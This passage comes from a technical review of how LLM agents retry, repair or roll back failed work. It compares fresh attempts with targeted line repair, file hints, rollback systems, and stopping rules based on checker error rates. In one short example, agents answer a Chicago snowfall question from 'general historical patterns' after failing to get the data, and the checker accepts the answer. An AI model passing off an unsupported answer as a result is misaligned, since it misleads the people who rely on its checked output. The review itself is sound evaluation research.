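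The other part, that a fresh attempt is at least as good as a repair, remains untested for these agents. The rise from 51% to 59% comes from comparing a repair with no second try, so a fresh attempt might have produced some or all of the same gain. To settle this, Cuadron and Gupta would have needed a version in which the loop undoes the failed request's changes and gives the agent the same request again at equal cost.

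They did run each chain eight times, and on average at least one attempt succeeded for 71% of chains, compared with 59% with repairs, but this took up to eight times the work. The averages for one and eight attempts imply that two attempts would complete between 54% and 67% of chains. Running the second attempt only when the first had failed would add about 50% to the work, whereas the repairs raised the median number of model calls per chain by only 8% to 35%. Repair therefore looks more efficient than restarting a whole chain, but restarting the whole chain is a wasteful way to start over, because it repeats up to 19 requests that had gone well.

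Redoing only the failed request would take far fewer model calls. A repair round took between 12 and 98 calls, depending on the agent, while an average request took 9 to 37. Failed requests are probably harder than average, but a clean second try would probably not take many more calls than a repair, and might take fewer.

How often a fresh attempt would succeed depends on how many of the failures are random. Another model, or the same model in another attempt, completed about 96% of the failed requests when starting from working code, so few were impossible. In the project lkml, Claude Fable 5 failed a request by "fixing" a neighbouring function that was already right, but it passed the same request in five of its eight attempts, so a fresh attempt would have had a good chance. But Claude Opus 4.8 failed the cleo request all eight times. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain,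 they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some requests are therefore hard for every model, and a fresh attempt at those would often fail again.

Other controls in the experiment separate the effect of the old conversation from that of the old code. Starting a new conversation on the broken code, without any message, did not make the next request more likely to succeed, so clearing the agent's memory is not enough if the loop leaves the faulty code in place. Replacing the broken code did seem to help. Three of the agents failed 9 to 19 points less often on the next request when they started from the developers' correct code instead of their own broken code, although for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

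Other experiments suggest that anchoring does little harm to strong agents. The penalty Verma found had almost vanished at a single-try success rate of 71%, and current agents complete individual requests far more often than that. The restarts by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, described earlier, also worked better when the agent had the old code edits available than when it started from scratch, though no checker had yet rejected those edits.

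Fresh attempts are the better default for a small model, since they use less compute and succeed at least as often. For a strong agent whose checker can name the failing test, one repair round with that name is worth trying before starting over, but a long series of rejections without any detail is not. Once the agent knows a test's name, that test can no longer be one of the reserved checks.

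## Rewriting only the suspect lines of code

A model given its whole failed program tends to copy it, mistakes included. A loop can try to prevent this by deleting the lines that seem wrong and having the model rewrite only those. Each attempt is then short and takes little compute, and the rest of the program stays unchanged. But the loop must first identify which lines to delete, a task called *fault localisation*.

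### How tests point to a line

One long-established method finds suspect lines using only a set of tests and a record of which lines each test ran. It treats lines that run mostly in failing tests as more suspect than lines that also run in many passing tests.

Suppose a Python function should charge children under 12 half price for a ticket. Its fourth line divides with `//`, which rounds down, so half of $15 comes out as $7 instead of $7.50. The developer has four tests, which cover a child and an adult at full prices of $10 and $15. Only the test for the child's $15 ticket fails.

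| Line | Code | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def ticket_price(age, full):` | – | – | – |
| 2 | `price = full` | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | `if age < 12:` | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | `price = full // 2` | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | `return price` | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |

The scores come from the *Ochiai formula*:

score = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

Here n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and N_f is the total number of failing tests. Line 4 scores 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71, and the others score 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.50. A line scores the maximum of 1 when every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

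The formula picks the faulty line here. But it would give the same scores if line 4 were correct and line 3 wrongly read `age <= 12`, with a test for a 12-year-old as the only failure. This happens because coverage records only which lines ran. In a function without branches, every test runs every line, so all the scores tie.

Jha used this method and selected the whole stretch of code containing the lines tied for the highest score. If that stretch covered more than 60% of the program, Jha treated the fault as impossible to locate. Otherwise, the model received the code before and after the stretch and wrote new code to go between them, which is called *infilling*. In the ticket example, it would receive lines 1 to 3 and line 5. Some code models have special markers for infilling, and Jha used an ordinary prompt to ask the others to fill a marked gap.

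### Suspect lines against a fresh attempt

Jha's three main models had 26 to 32 billion parameters. Each wrote one program per task for three collections of Python exercises, and 488 of these programs failed the full tests. Where the tests pointed to a fault, the model had 16 tries with each of three methods:

- *Fresh attempt:* write the whole program again from the original task.
- *Suspect lines:* rewrite only the stretch with the highest score.
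- *Random lines:* rewrite an equally long stretch elsewhere, as the placebo.

With only the public tests, which are the ones a real loop would have, Jha could locate a fault in 44 of the 488 wrong programs, or 9.0%. The most common obstacle was that no public test failed, which happened with 212 of the programs. If the public tests were used as the checker, f would be 43% on these programs, and the loop would return those 212 without trying to repair them.

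Jha also located faults using up to 80 extra tests per task, which raised the number of usable programs to 177. Most of the rest were unusable because too many lines tied for the highest score. The results for these 177 programs are an optimistic estimate of what targeted repair can do, because a real loop would not have the extra tests.

| Method | Tries that succeeded | Programs fixed within 16 tries | Tries that reproduced the failed program |
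|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 10.1% | 27.8% | 10.2% |
| Suspect lines | 4.4% | 6.8% | 48.9% |
| Random lines | 1.1% | 1.1% | 41.4% |

Fresh attempts fixed 40 programs that rewriting the suspect lines never fixed, and the reverse happened for only three.

The comparison with random lines is less clear. Before the experiment, Jha set a minimum advantage of five percentage points per try for targeted repair, but it beat the random-line placebo by only 3.2. When Jha tested each model separately, none showed a statistically significant difference. Targeting the suspect lines probably helps, but the gain is smaller than the loss from not starting over.

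Jha later added a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, to see whether rewriting the suspect lines would also do worse than fresh attempts in another model family. The table shows the success rate per try of rewriting the suspect lines minus that of each alternative, in percentage points.

| Model | Programs | Compared with random lines | Compared with fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91 | +1.3 | −7.1 |
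| Qwen3.6-27B | 52 | +2.9 | −9.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34 | +8.8 | +2.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 | +0.6 | −11.3 |

Mistral had the largest loss. Its fresh attempts fixed every program that its targeted tries fixed, plus 25 more. Gemma-4 is the exception, but with only 34 programs, its result is compatible with a small loss as well as a gain. Gemma had no infilling markers, so Jha reran both Qwen models with the kind of prompt used for Gemma. Their targeted tries still did worse than fresh attempts, which suggests that the prompt does not explain Gemma's result. Gemma is also the only one of the four models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but one such model is too few to show whether the design matters.

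With the public tests alone, the experiment did not show whether targeted tries or fresh attempts succeed more often. On those 44 programs, 10.7% of the targeted tries and 12.4% of the fresh attempts succeeded, but the true difference could be several percentage points in either direction.

### What the short tries save

A targeted try generates 21.7 tokens on average and a fresh attempt generates 371.1, so all 16 targeted tries generate fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. The 16 tries fixed 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt fixed 10.1%. Targeted tries fixed more programs only when the token budget was too small for one fresh attempt. Counting the tokens the model reads would make targeted tries look worse, because each targeted prompt contains the rest of the program.

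Dividing tokens by the success rate makes targeted repair look misleadingly efficient, at about 490 tokens per successful try compared with 3,700 per successful fresh attempt. A loop needs only one success per task, and the targeted successes were concentrated on a few programs. The targeted tries fixed 12 programs, six of them on at least 15 of the 16 tries.

Trying one targeted repair before the first fresh attempt would roughly break even on tokens. The repair uses about 22 tokens and has a 4.4% chance of saving at least 371, so it saves at least 16 on average. It would also add a second code path to maintain, used only for the minority of failures that the tests can locate.

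### Why the model writes the same lines again

In almost half of the targeted tries, the model put back exactly the code that Jha had removed. The model also wrote the surrounding code, which strongly suggests what was there before. In the ticket example, a model that wrote `full // 2` once may well write it again when it sees the same lines above and below the gap. Deleting the suspect lines does not prevent anchoring, because the rest of the program can act as the anchor.

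Repetition explains only part of targeted repair's lower success rate. Among tries that changed the program, 8.5% of the targeted ones succeeded, compared with 11.3% of the fresh ones. Jha also extended the section to be rewritten by two lines on each side, which increased its median length from one line to five and cut exact repetition to under 5% of tries. The wider edits still did worse than fresh attempts. A mistake in a short function may come from the overall approach, and a model that can change only five lines has to keep that approach.

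Jha's result covers single functions and classes, models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, and edits to one continuous stretch of code. The method hardly worked with smaller models. With three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 65.5% of the programs with newly filled gaps were not valid Python. The targeted attempts used the failing tests only to choose which lines to rewrite, and the model saw the surrounding code but not the test output. An agent given both the location and the name of the failing test might do better, considering how much the name alone helped the agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested. Luan and colleagues found the opposite of Jha's result in multi-agent runs, where targeted repair did better than rerunning.

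### Finding the right file in a large repository

An agent working in a repository with thousands of files has to decide where to look. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) tested whether naming the likely files helps. Three agents worked on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and they could open and edit any file even when given hints. They resolved 44.7% of the issues without hints, about 49% with files predicted by either of two small models, and 52.4% with the files the developers had actually changed.

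To produce the hints, the smaller of the two predicting models read about 7,000 tokens per task, while the repair took between 300,000 and 1.4 million. Each agent ran only once per task in each condition. Jha found no study of this kind that included fresh attempts at a matched budget or hints naming random files, so nobody has separated the value of the right location from that of simply trying again. For a retry loop, the useful comparison would be between second attempts with and without a file hint. Retrying and targeted repair are compatible, since a fresh attempt can start with a hint about where to look.

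Newer agents seem to need less help finding the faulty code. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave three models the output of six localisation methods, three on SWE-bench Verified and three on a benchmark of Java bugs. The success rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. None of these changes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without help, the agents opened a file that needed changing on 88.6% to 99.4% of tasks. With help they opened one sooner, but in 13 combinations the localisation method used more tokens than it saved.

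Differences in model ability do not fully explain why the two studies disagree. The weakest model that Shi and colleagues tested solved about 58% of SWE-bench Verified without hints, more than any model in *Loc2Repair*. A time limit may also have contributed. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as a failure if it had no valid patch after 30 minutes, and the hints shortened the average run, which could have let more runs finish in time.

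Telling an agent the cause of a bug can help more than telling it the location. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73.4% of tasks unaided and 74.2% when given the right files. It solved 77.8% with a description of the bug's cause, and 80.0% with both the cause and the exact functions or classes. When Shi and colleagues removed clues about the location from the issues, providing the right files raised the solve rate by 4.0 points instead of 0.8. An agent with access to the correct fix wrote the descriptions of causes, so a real loop might not have equally good ones.

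### From the file to the line

A model that knows which file to change still has to find the right lines, but telling it the lines may help little. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, which wrote each patch in one response, without tools. The model solved 3.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when it saw no source code and 56.2% when it saw the files that needed changing. An agent that can search the repository would solve more than 3.6% without being given those files, so giving them would help it much less. Marking the exact lines as well made almost no difference, with an average of 0.8 fewer tasks solved out of 500. Adding related files chosen by a language model raised the success rate from 56.2% to 60.6%.

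*Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs of 640 faulty programs from programming contests. Exact bug locations did generally help, though less when the bugs were more complex. These locations came from the true fixes, which a retry loop does not have, and the study did not test fresh attempts either.

A wrong location does the most harm when the model cannot edit anything else. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) found in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* that when a localisation system ranked a right file first, it picked a right function only 45.0% of the time. In the same paper, three small models that could rewrite only the function they received fixed the bug in 60 of 243 tries when it was the right function, and in 2 of 484 when it was not. In a separate set of repairs, the model received the whole file and could edit any part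 of it. It succeeded in 18 of 67 tries when the system had picked the right function and in 15 of 117 when it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. A loop should therefore pass on a location as advice and let the agent edit elsewhere.

Many bugs have no faulty line to find. Shi and colleagues found that 52.4% of the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified add code in at least one place without changing any existing line there, and 20.0% consist only of additions. Correct fixes for the same issue can also change different lines, which happened 39.3% of the time when at least two of a model's patches succeeded.

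### Models that rewrite when asked to repair

A model asked to fix a faulty program may write a new one instead. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by planting bugs in correct programs, so the necessary changes are known. Its *edit precision* is roughly the share of a model's line changes that were necessary for the fix, which is different from the precision of a retry loop.

Models that pass the tests about equally often can differ widely in edit precision. On programs with single-line bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests 75.7% of the time with an edit precision of 71.8%, while GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% of the time with an edit precision of 39.7%. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% vs. 75.8%) but had lower edit precision (60.9% vs. 77.8%).

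The models had instructions to change as little as possible. Without that instruction, GPT-5.1-Codex's edit precision fell below 20%. Letting models revise their programs up to three times raised the pass rate but not the edit precision, even when they saw the tests and error messages. The coding agent Claude Code, which could also use the tests, reached an edit precision of only about 50%.

Some repairs in a retry loop may therefore be closer to fresh attempts made with the old program in the prompt. A developer comparing repair with resampling should record how much of the program each repair changed, because the prompt alone does not show whether the model repaired the program or wrote a new one.

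### When a small edit is worth having

A small change also takes less time to review. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, describe a function with a mistake in one line. GPT-5.4 fixed it by deleting five lines and adding 60, including input checks that no test required. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix, but a reviewer would have to read all of it. At the earlier rate of $60 an hour, ten extra minutes of reading would cost $10, more than the $8.42 that each correct output cost in the example loop.

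A large change can also alter behaviour that no test covers, or remove a choice that an earlier developer made on purpose. Zhu and colleagues labelled 530 passing repairs that made especially large edits, and found that 34.7% had changed the function's outputs, side effects or treatment of its input data.

Asking for a small edit takes almost no extra effort. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" and compared the results across 50 combinations of frontier models and settings. Unnecessary changes fell from about 20% of the program to 13%, and the share of programs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. The bugs were artificial and the functions were short, so the gain could differ in a large repository.

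These reasons for small edits apply to code that people already use and understand, but rarely to a patch that the agent just wrote and the checker rejected. In a repository, the loop can discard the failed patch, restore the original code and start a fresh attempt with instructions to keep its changes small.

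## Going back to the step that went wrong

Several studies of longer agent runs have found that repair did better than a fresh attempt, although in Jha's experiments it usually did worse on short functions. A long run can contain a lot of correct work before its first mistake. With rollback, a program keeps that work by restoring the recorded run to a chosen step, changing something there and letting the agent continue.

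*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example from a simulated online shop. An agent had to work out what a customer was owed for late deliveries, refund that amount and email the customer. It issued the refunds, but at step 43 of 44 it sent an email that lacked required information. Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state before that step, replaced the email with one written by another model, and let the same agent finish. Nine models each wrote a replacement, and with seven of the replacements the agent succeeded in all five continuations. When the original email was sent again from the restored state, the agent succeeded in one of five.

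### Restoring a run

Rollback has to restore both the agent's context (the conversation so far) and its working environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both each time the model makes a decision. The agent chooses when to go back and how far. It also writes a note about what it has tried, which the program adds to the restored context. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed its parts one at a time.

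| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Restores context and files, adds the note | 87.8% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |
| Does not restore the context | 65.9% |
| Does not add the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than never going back. The files still contained changes from the discarded steps, but most of the record of those changes was gone. Going back without a note was also worse, probably because the agent often repeated its mistake. Even the full system restores only files in the agent's working directory, so it cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment.

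A program can also rebuild a run from a log. Luan and colleagues record every model response and tool result. To return to a step, their program restarts the agents and answers each request from the log, after checking that the request matches the recorded one. At the chosen step, the program adds an instruction and switches back to live calls. This *replay* avoids generating the early steps again, but it restores only what the agents saw. If the log contains a message that an order exists, replaying the message does not create the order. Of the 200 tasks in their experiment, 70 involved changing data, and they did not exclude runs that might depend on such changes.

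An agent can act differently even when it continues from an identical history. Replaying a failed run up to the failing step reproduced the failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. In 71% of cases, replay reused only two or three recorded events, and the difference was about 10 percentage points. When replay reused at least nine events, the difference was 26 points.

### One guided restart against three reruns

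Luan and colleagues used replay to repair the 536 failed web runs described earlier. Simple rules check for four symptoms as a run unfolds: breaking a constraint in the task, repeating actions without progress, carrying on despite an error, and acting against the stated plan. When a rule fires, a language model judges whether the symptom is real. Neither the rules nor the model has access to the right answer. The program goes back to the first step with a high enough score and prompts the agent to reconsider, naming the symptom and the evidence for it.

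| Method | Tries allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at the suspicious step, with specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |
| Complete rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Complete rerun, asked to reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Complete rerun, with a critic's general advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart at a random step, with general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart at the last step, with general advice | 1 | 1.31% |

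The guided restart repaired significantly more failures than complete reruns in each of the three multi-agent frameworks. It also outperformed the random restart, so rollback alone does not explain the result. However, the random restart began from a different step and used less specific advice, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the choice of step and how much from the advice.

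The size of the advantage over reruns is uncertain because the setup may have weakened the reruns. All runs used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at temperature 0, which reduces the variation that resampling depends on. The rerun prompt also asked for only the final answer and "a short note about what evidence would be needed", which may have encouraged agents to answer without searching. The logs contain 1,021 model calls for more than 1,500 reruns, fewer than one per rerun. Some reruns may have crashed, or the logs may be incomplete, but the logged calls can hardly represent 1,500 full attempts at difficult web tasks.

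The guided restart also needs a judge, which a plain rerun does not. The judge examines only steps that trigger a rule, which limits the extra work. According to the logs, the guided restart took about 12 calls per repair and reruns took 28, but the same doubt about the logs applies to this comparison.

Some accepted reruns had not fixed anything. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, and the agents could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In one rerun, the agents answered 30% but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. In the two reruns with feedback, the agents said they could not determine the rate, and the checker rejected both answers.

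Rerunning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Luan and colleagues made 162 reruns of successful runs, and 85 of them failed. If a checker wrongly rejected a correct output from one of these systems, the next attempt would fail about half the time.

### What to tell the agent after going back

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several messages after the same rollback. Agents running small models looked up facts with tools and reported a total. One test recalculated the total from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required lookup. Together they flagged 55 wrong runs and none of the 63 right ones. The program returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue.

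| Message added after rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling from that step) | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| What the check found, with the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Each figure is an average over three repeats. After correction for multiple comparisons, naming the failed check was the only method that did significantly better than resampling. Giving the agent more information didn't improve results further, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the right total. Cuadron and Gupta also found that naming the failing tests helped agents repair long programming projects.

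More resampling would not easily close the gap. If every run had the same 16% chance of recovering with each continuation, three resampled continuations would recover 41% of runs, and fewer if that chance varied between runs. One continuation that was given the name of the check recovered 45%. Each continuation took two or three model calls on average.

Dubey did not compare rollback with fresh attempts from the beginning. Every resampled continuation kept the run's earlier steps, so it also kept any wrong facts the agent had collected. A fresh attempt could have replaced them. Some failures need a remedy other than retrying. In a separate test with 25 live runs, retrying did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result again.

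Agents can also stop following advice as a run goes on. *AgentTether* diagnoses a failed run and puts its advice at the start of the next one. In 173 such reruns, 71% of agents were still following all the advice after five tool calls, and fewer than half after thirteen. Reminders during the run raised the share of failures repaired from 60.2% to 69.1%.

*Sentry* gives all its advice during the run and does not roll back. In the 200 paired continuations described earlier, the advice improved the final score in 74 pairs, lowered it in 25 and made no difference in 101. The timing of the advice also matters. When the researchers removed the check on whether an intervention was needed, the average score on simulated shopping tasks fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent scored without help.

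### Subtracting the luck of a second try

Canale and Soulis compare each correction with a control. They have the agent continue five times after the corrected action and five times after its own original action at the same step. The correction's score is the difference between the two success rates.

Thirteen models read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and chose one step in each run and a replacement action for it. The models knew that the run had failed but not why, and they could not send the agent any advice. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points: the agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok's corrections, compared with about 4.5% after its own original actions. The other models scored between +32.3 and +48.4, and none of the differences between models was significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

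Comparison with the placebo can also show that a correction does harm. In the email example, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of the last refund instead of the email. No continuation succeeded after this change, but three of five succeeded after the original refund, so the score was −60 points.

These scores come only from failures that resampling rarely fixed. Canale and Soulis started with 124 failures, gave the agent two more attempts at each task, and kept the 78 where at least one of those attempts also failed. They then restarted each of these runs at its first irreversible action and kept the 62 where at most one of five continuations succeeded. These restarts succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. A real retry loop would also encounter the half that was excluded, and fresh attempts would probably fix many of those failures.

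Even in the selected runs, continuing from a random step with the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time. The selection tested only one restart point per run, and resampling from other points evidently worked better.

Stronger agents had few failures of this kind. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 92% of a set of refund tasks on the first attempt. Across 210 runs it had only three recurring failures, and 60% to 80% of restarts then succeeded. Most of its failures would therefore need no diagnosis.

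Another useful comparison would be to give the whole task to the diagnosing model, because the failed runs came from deliberately small models and many of the models that corrected them were stronger. Diagnosis may still take less compute than a new 66-step run, since the transcripts averaged about 14,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +40.6 points with an average of 283 reasoning tokens per diagnosis.

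### Trying a correction at every step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and web research. The method generates up to three corrections for each step except the last, and tests what would happen after each correction. A run counts as repaired if any correction leads to success.

A ten-step run allows 27 tries. If each try had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, 42% of the failures would appear to be repaired through luck alone. Bonagiri and colleagues did not include a resampling arm with the same number of tries, so it is unknown how many repairs were due to luck.

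Many of the successes were predictions, because a language model estimated whether the corrected run would have succeeded on the two web benchmarks. The researchers examined 30 repairs from each benchmark and confirmed 91% on one and 86% on the other. The prompts for generating corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a web benchmark where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9% of failures.

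The programming results also contain an error. For the MBPP exercises, the paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 tasks, but these add up to 1,011. Depending on which number is wrong, the repair rate on these exercises could be from 41% to 47%, which changes the overall rate by only about two points. Self-Refine, which revises the whole answer, repaired 80.3% of its failures on the same exercises.

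On the mathematics problems, recording the run in a form suitable for repair lowered first-try accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought accuracy back to 88.1%. The 42.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step repair beats a fresh attempt.

### How far back to go

Repairs that start at the last step usually come too late. *AgentTether* examined 78 failed banking runs in which the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure, and it led to 3.2 further errors on average. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points.

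Going back to the last step can still be the right choice when a single action is missing at the end. Models freely chose the last step in 117 cases, and 90% of the continuations succeeded.

Even people who read the whole run may disagree about where it went wrong. Luan and colleagues had three annotators review failures independently, and all three chose the same step in 73.9% of them. A run can have several good restart points. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a program could make it read the policy at step 5 or correct the amount at step 40. The early fix relies on the agent to apply the policy correctly, while the late one requires someone to know the right amount.

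In Canale and Soulis, corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped scored +41.1 points on average, and those that redid the faulty action scored +46.5. The two groups covered different failures, so the difference does not show that later corrections are better. Agreement between models may be a more useful guide to where to correct. Corrections at the step that most other models had chosen scored +48.1, and those at other steps scored +30.5.

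### What a fresh start throws away

Zhuang and colleagues describe a task in which starting over and carrying on both failed. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then make a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

- An agent that carried on could not recreate the exact originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.
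- An agent that started over got the original files back but lost its library repairs. It made 26 new attempts, with notes from the earlier ones, and none met all ten requirements.
- An agent that went back to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs and recovered the files. It then used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

Rollback solved more of the 82 tasks than either alternative, with a modest lead on the tasks with the shortest runs and a much larger one on the others. But Zhuang and colleagues built these tasks so that doing things in the wrong order would cause a failure, which favours a method that can undo work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that they did not design, rollback solved 83.1%, carrying on solved 78.7% and starting over with notes solved 70.8%. Rollback's lead over carrying on was only about four tasks. They set no limit on time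 or tokens, so the comparison does not show which method is best for a given amount of either. They also did not test starting over without notes.

Rollback can save money even without a diagnosis. *SWE-Replay* (2026) starts some new attempts at coding tasks from steps recorded in earlier attempts. Restoring the code takes seconds. Compared with independent attempts from the beginning, this approach had similar or slightly higher success rates in most tests, and its average cost was 3% to 17% lower. With Gemini 3 Pro in one scaffold, it resolved 75.6% of issues instead of 75.4% and cost 17% less.

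### Why long runs differ from short functions

Suppose a fresh attempt gets the early part of a task right with probability A, and an agent that has done so completes the rest with probability B. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability A × B. A rollback succeeds with probability c × B, where c is the chance that the restored run contains no earlier mistake. If the rollback repeats only a share w of the work, it gives more successes for the same cost when

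c > A × w

With A = 0.5 and w = 0.4, the restart point only has to be sound more than 20% of the time. When a model writes a short function in one response, there is no completed early part to keep, so A and w are both 1 and even a perfect choice of restart point has no advantage. This fits the different results for functions and long runs, and the earlier calculation that step checks save the most on long tasks.

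Each time a retry from the same point fails, it becomes more likely that an earlier mistake went unnoticed, so rolling back to that point again is less likely to work. Suppose c = 0.6, B = 0.5, A = 0.5 and w = 0.4.

| Rollback to the same step | Chance of success if all earlier rollbacks failed | Successes per cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0.75 |
| Second | 21% | 0.54 |
| Third | 14% | 0.34 |
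| Fourth | 8% | 0.20 |

A fresh attempt takes one full run and succeeds 25% of the time. To get the most successes for the money, a loop should therefore start over after three failed rollbacks. If time matters more than money and a fresh attempt takes little longer than a rollback, the loop could start over after one.

The calculation assumes that rollback and a fresh attempt have the same chance, B, of completing the rest of the task. When a failure is systematic, B is close to zero and neither method will work without new information. Advice can raise B, which may explain why telling the agent which check failed helped so much more than resampling in Dubey's experiment.

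Every retry in *AgentTether* starts from the beginning, so its results separate the value of advice from that of rollback. The agent, running Qwen3.7-max, had up to three retries on each customer-service task it initially failed.

| Type of task | Failed at first | Repaired by blind retries | Repaired with advice and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 26 | 88% | 96% |
| Airline | 14 | 57% | 79% |
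| Banking | 83 | 27% | 59% |

Most of the retail failures were random enough for blind retries to fix, so advice repaired only two more. In banking, blind retries left 61 of the 83 failures unrepaired, and advice repaired 27 more. With GPT-5.4, advice raised the share of banking failures repaired from 17% to 65%. Across all the tasks that Qwen had failed, the method with advice also used 13% fewer tokens than blind retries, even counting the tokens used for diagnosis.

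A developer might not get the same gain, because the diagnosis used the benchmark's evidence about why the run had failed. That evidence was not enough on its own. Retries that received only the benchmark's assessment repaired 39% of all the failures, compared with 43% for blind retries. A separate model had to work out what the agent should do differently. A developer can use the pilot to find out whether diagnosis is worth the effort. If a few blind retries fix most failures, as they did in retail, few are left for diagnosis to repair.

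## When to stop, and how to compare the methods fairly

A repair round can fix a wrong output, but it can also break a right one. Let q be the chance that the current output is right, g the *fix rate* (the chance that a round makes a wrong output right) and d the damage rate. After one more round, the output is right with probability

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)g

The table uses g = 0.3 and d = 0.1, and the loop repairs every output whether or not it needs it.

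| Repair rounds | Starting at 90% right | Starting at 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

Both columns settle at g/(g + d), which is 75% here. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a curve of the same shape, with accuracy converging to a fixed ceiling.

Another round helps on average only if it fixes more than it breaks:

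(1 − q)g > qd

Equivalently, q must be below g/(g + d). This condition gets much stricter as outputs improve. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that g must be more than 3 times d when 75% of outputs are right, and more than 19 times d when 95% are.

How often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones both depend on what it sees. Reitich had the small model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading solutions by another small model, Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama also revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them without material from Mistral and 100 with it.

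Current agents do far less damage. At the rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured for GPT-5.6 (g = 0.30 and d = 0.014), a repair is worth making unless the output is already more than about 96% likely to be right.

### What the checker changes

Most loops repair only the outputs that the checker rejects, which shields most of the right ones. The q in the rule is then the chance that a *rejected* output is right:

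q(1 − t) / (q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

If 90% of outputs are right and the checker has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 32% of rejected outputs are right. That is below the 75% limit, so one repair round raises the overall share of right outputs from 90% to 92.4%. With a poor checker (t = 0.6, f = 0.4), 86% of rejected outputs are right, which is above the limit, so the same repair lowers the overall share to 88.2%.

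A repair that passes this test is better than leaving the output alone, but it may not be better than a fresh attempt. The loop should also compare the two options' chances, per dollar, of ending with a correct output, given that the task has already failed.

### Estimating q from repeated checks

The stopping rule needs a value of q for each output. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates q with a method called VRR-Stop. The model has four parameters: the checker's false acceptance rate f and false rejection rate 1 − t, and the repairer's g and d. In each round, the loop checks the output eight times and uses Bayes' rule to update q from the number of acceptances. It repairs the output only if (1 − q)g exceeds qd.

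The table applies the rule to rates measured in two settings, both with the model Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics problems.

| | Ordinary setting | Stress setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right before any repair | 74% | 70% |
| t | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| f | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| g | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| d | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Repair only if q is below | 95% | 29% |
| Estimated q if five of eight checks accept | 66% | 75% |
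| Decision | repair | stop |

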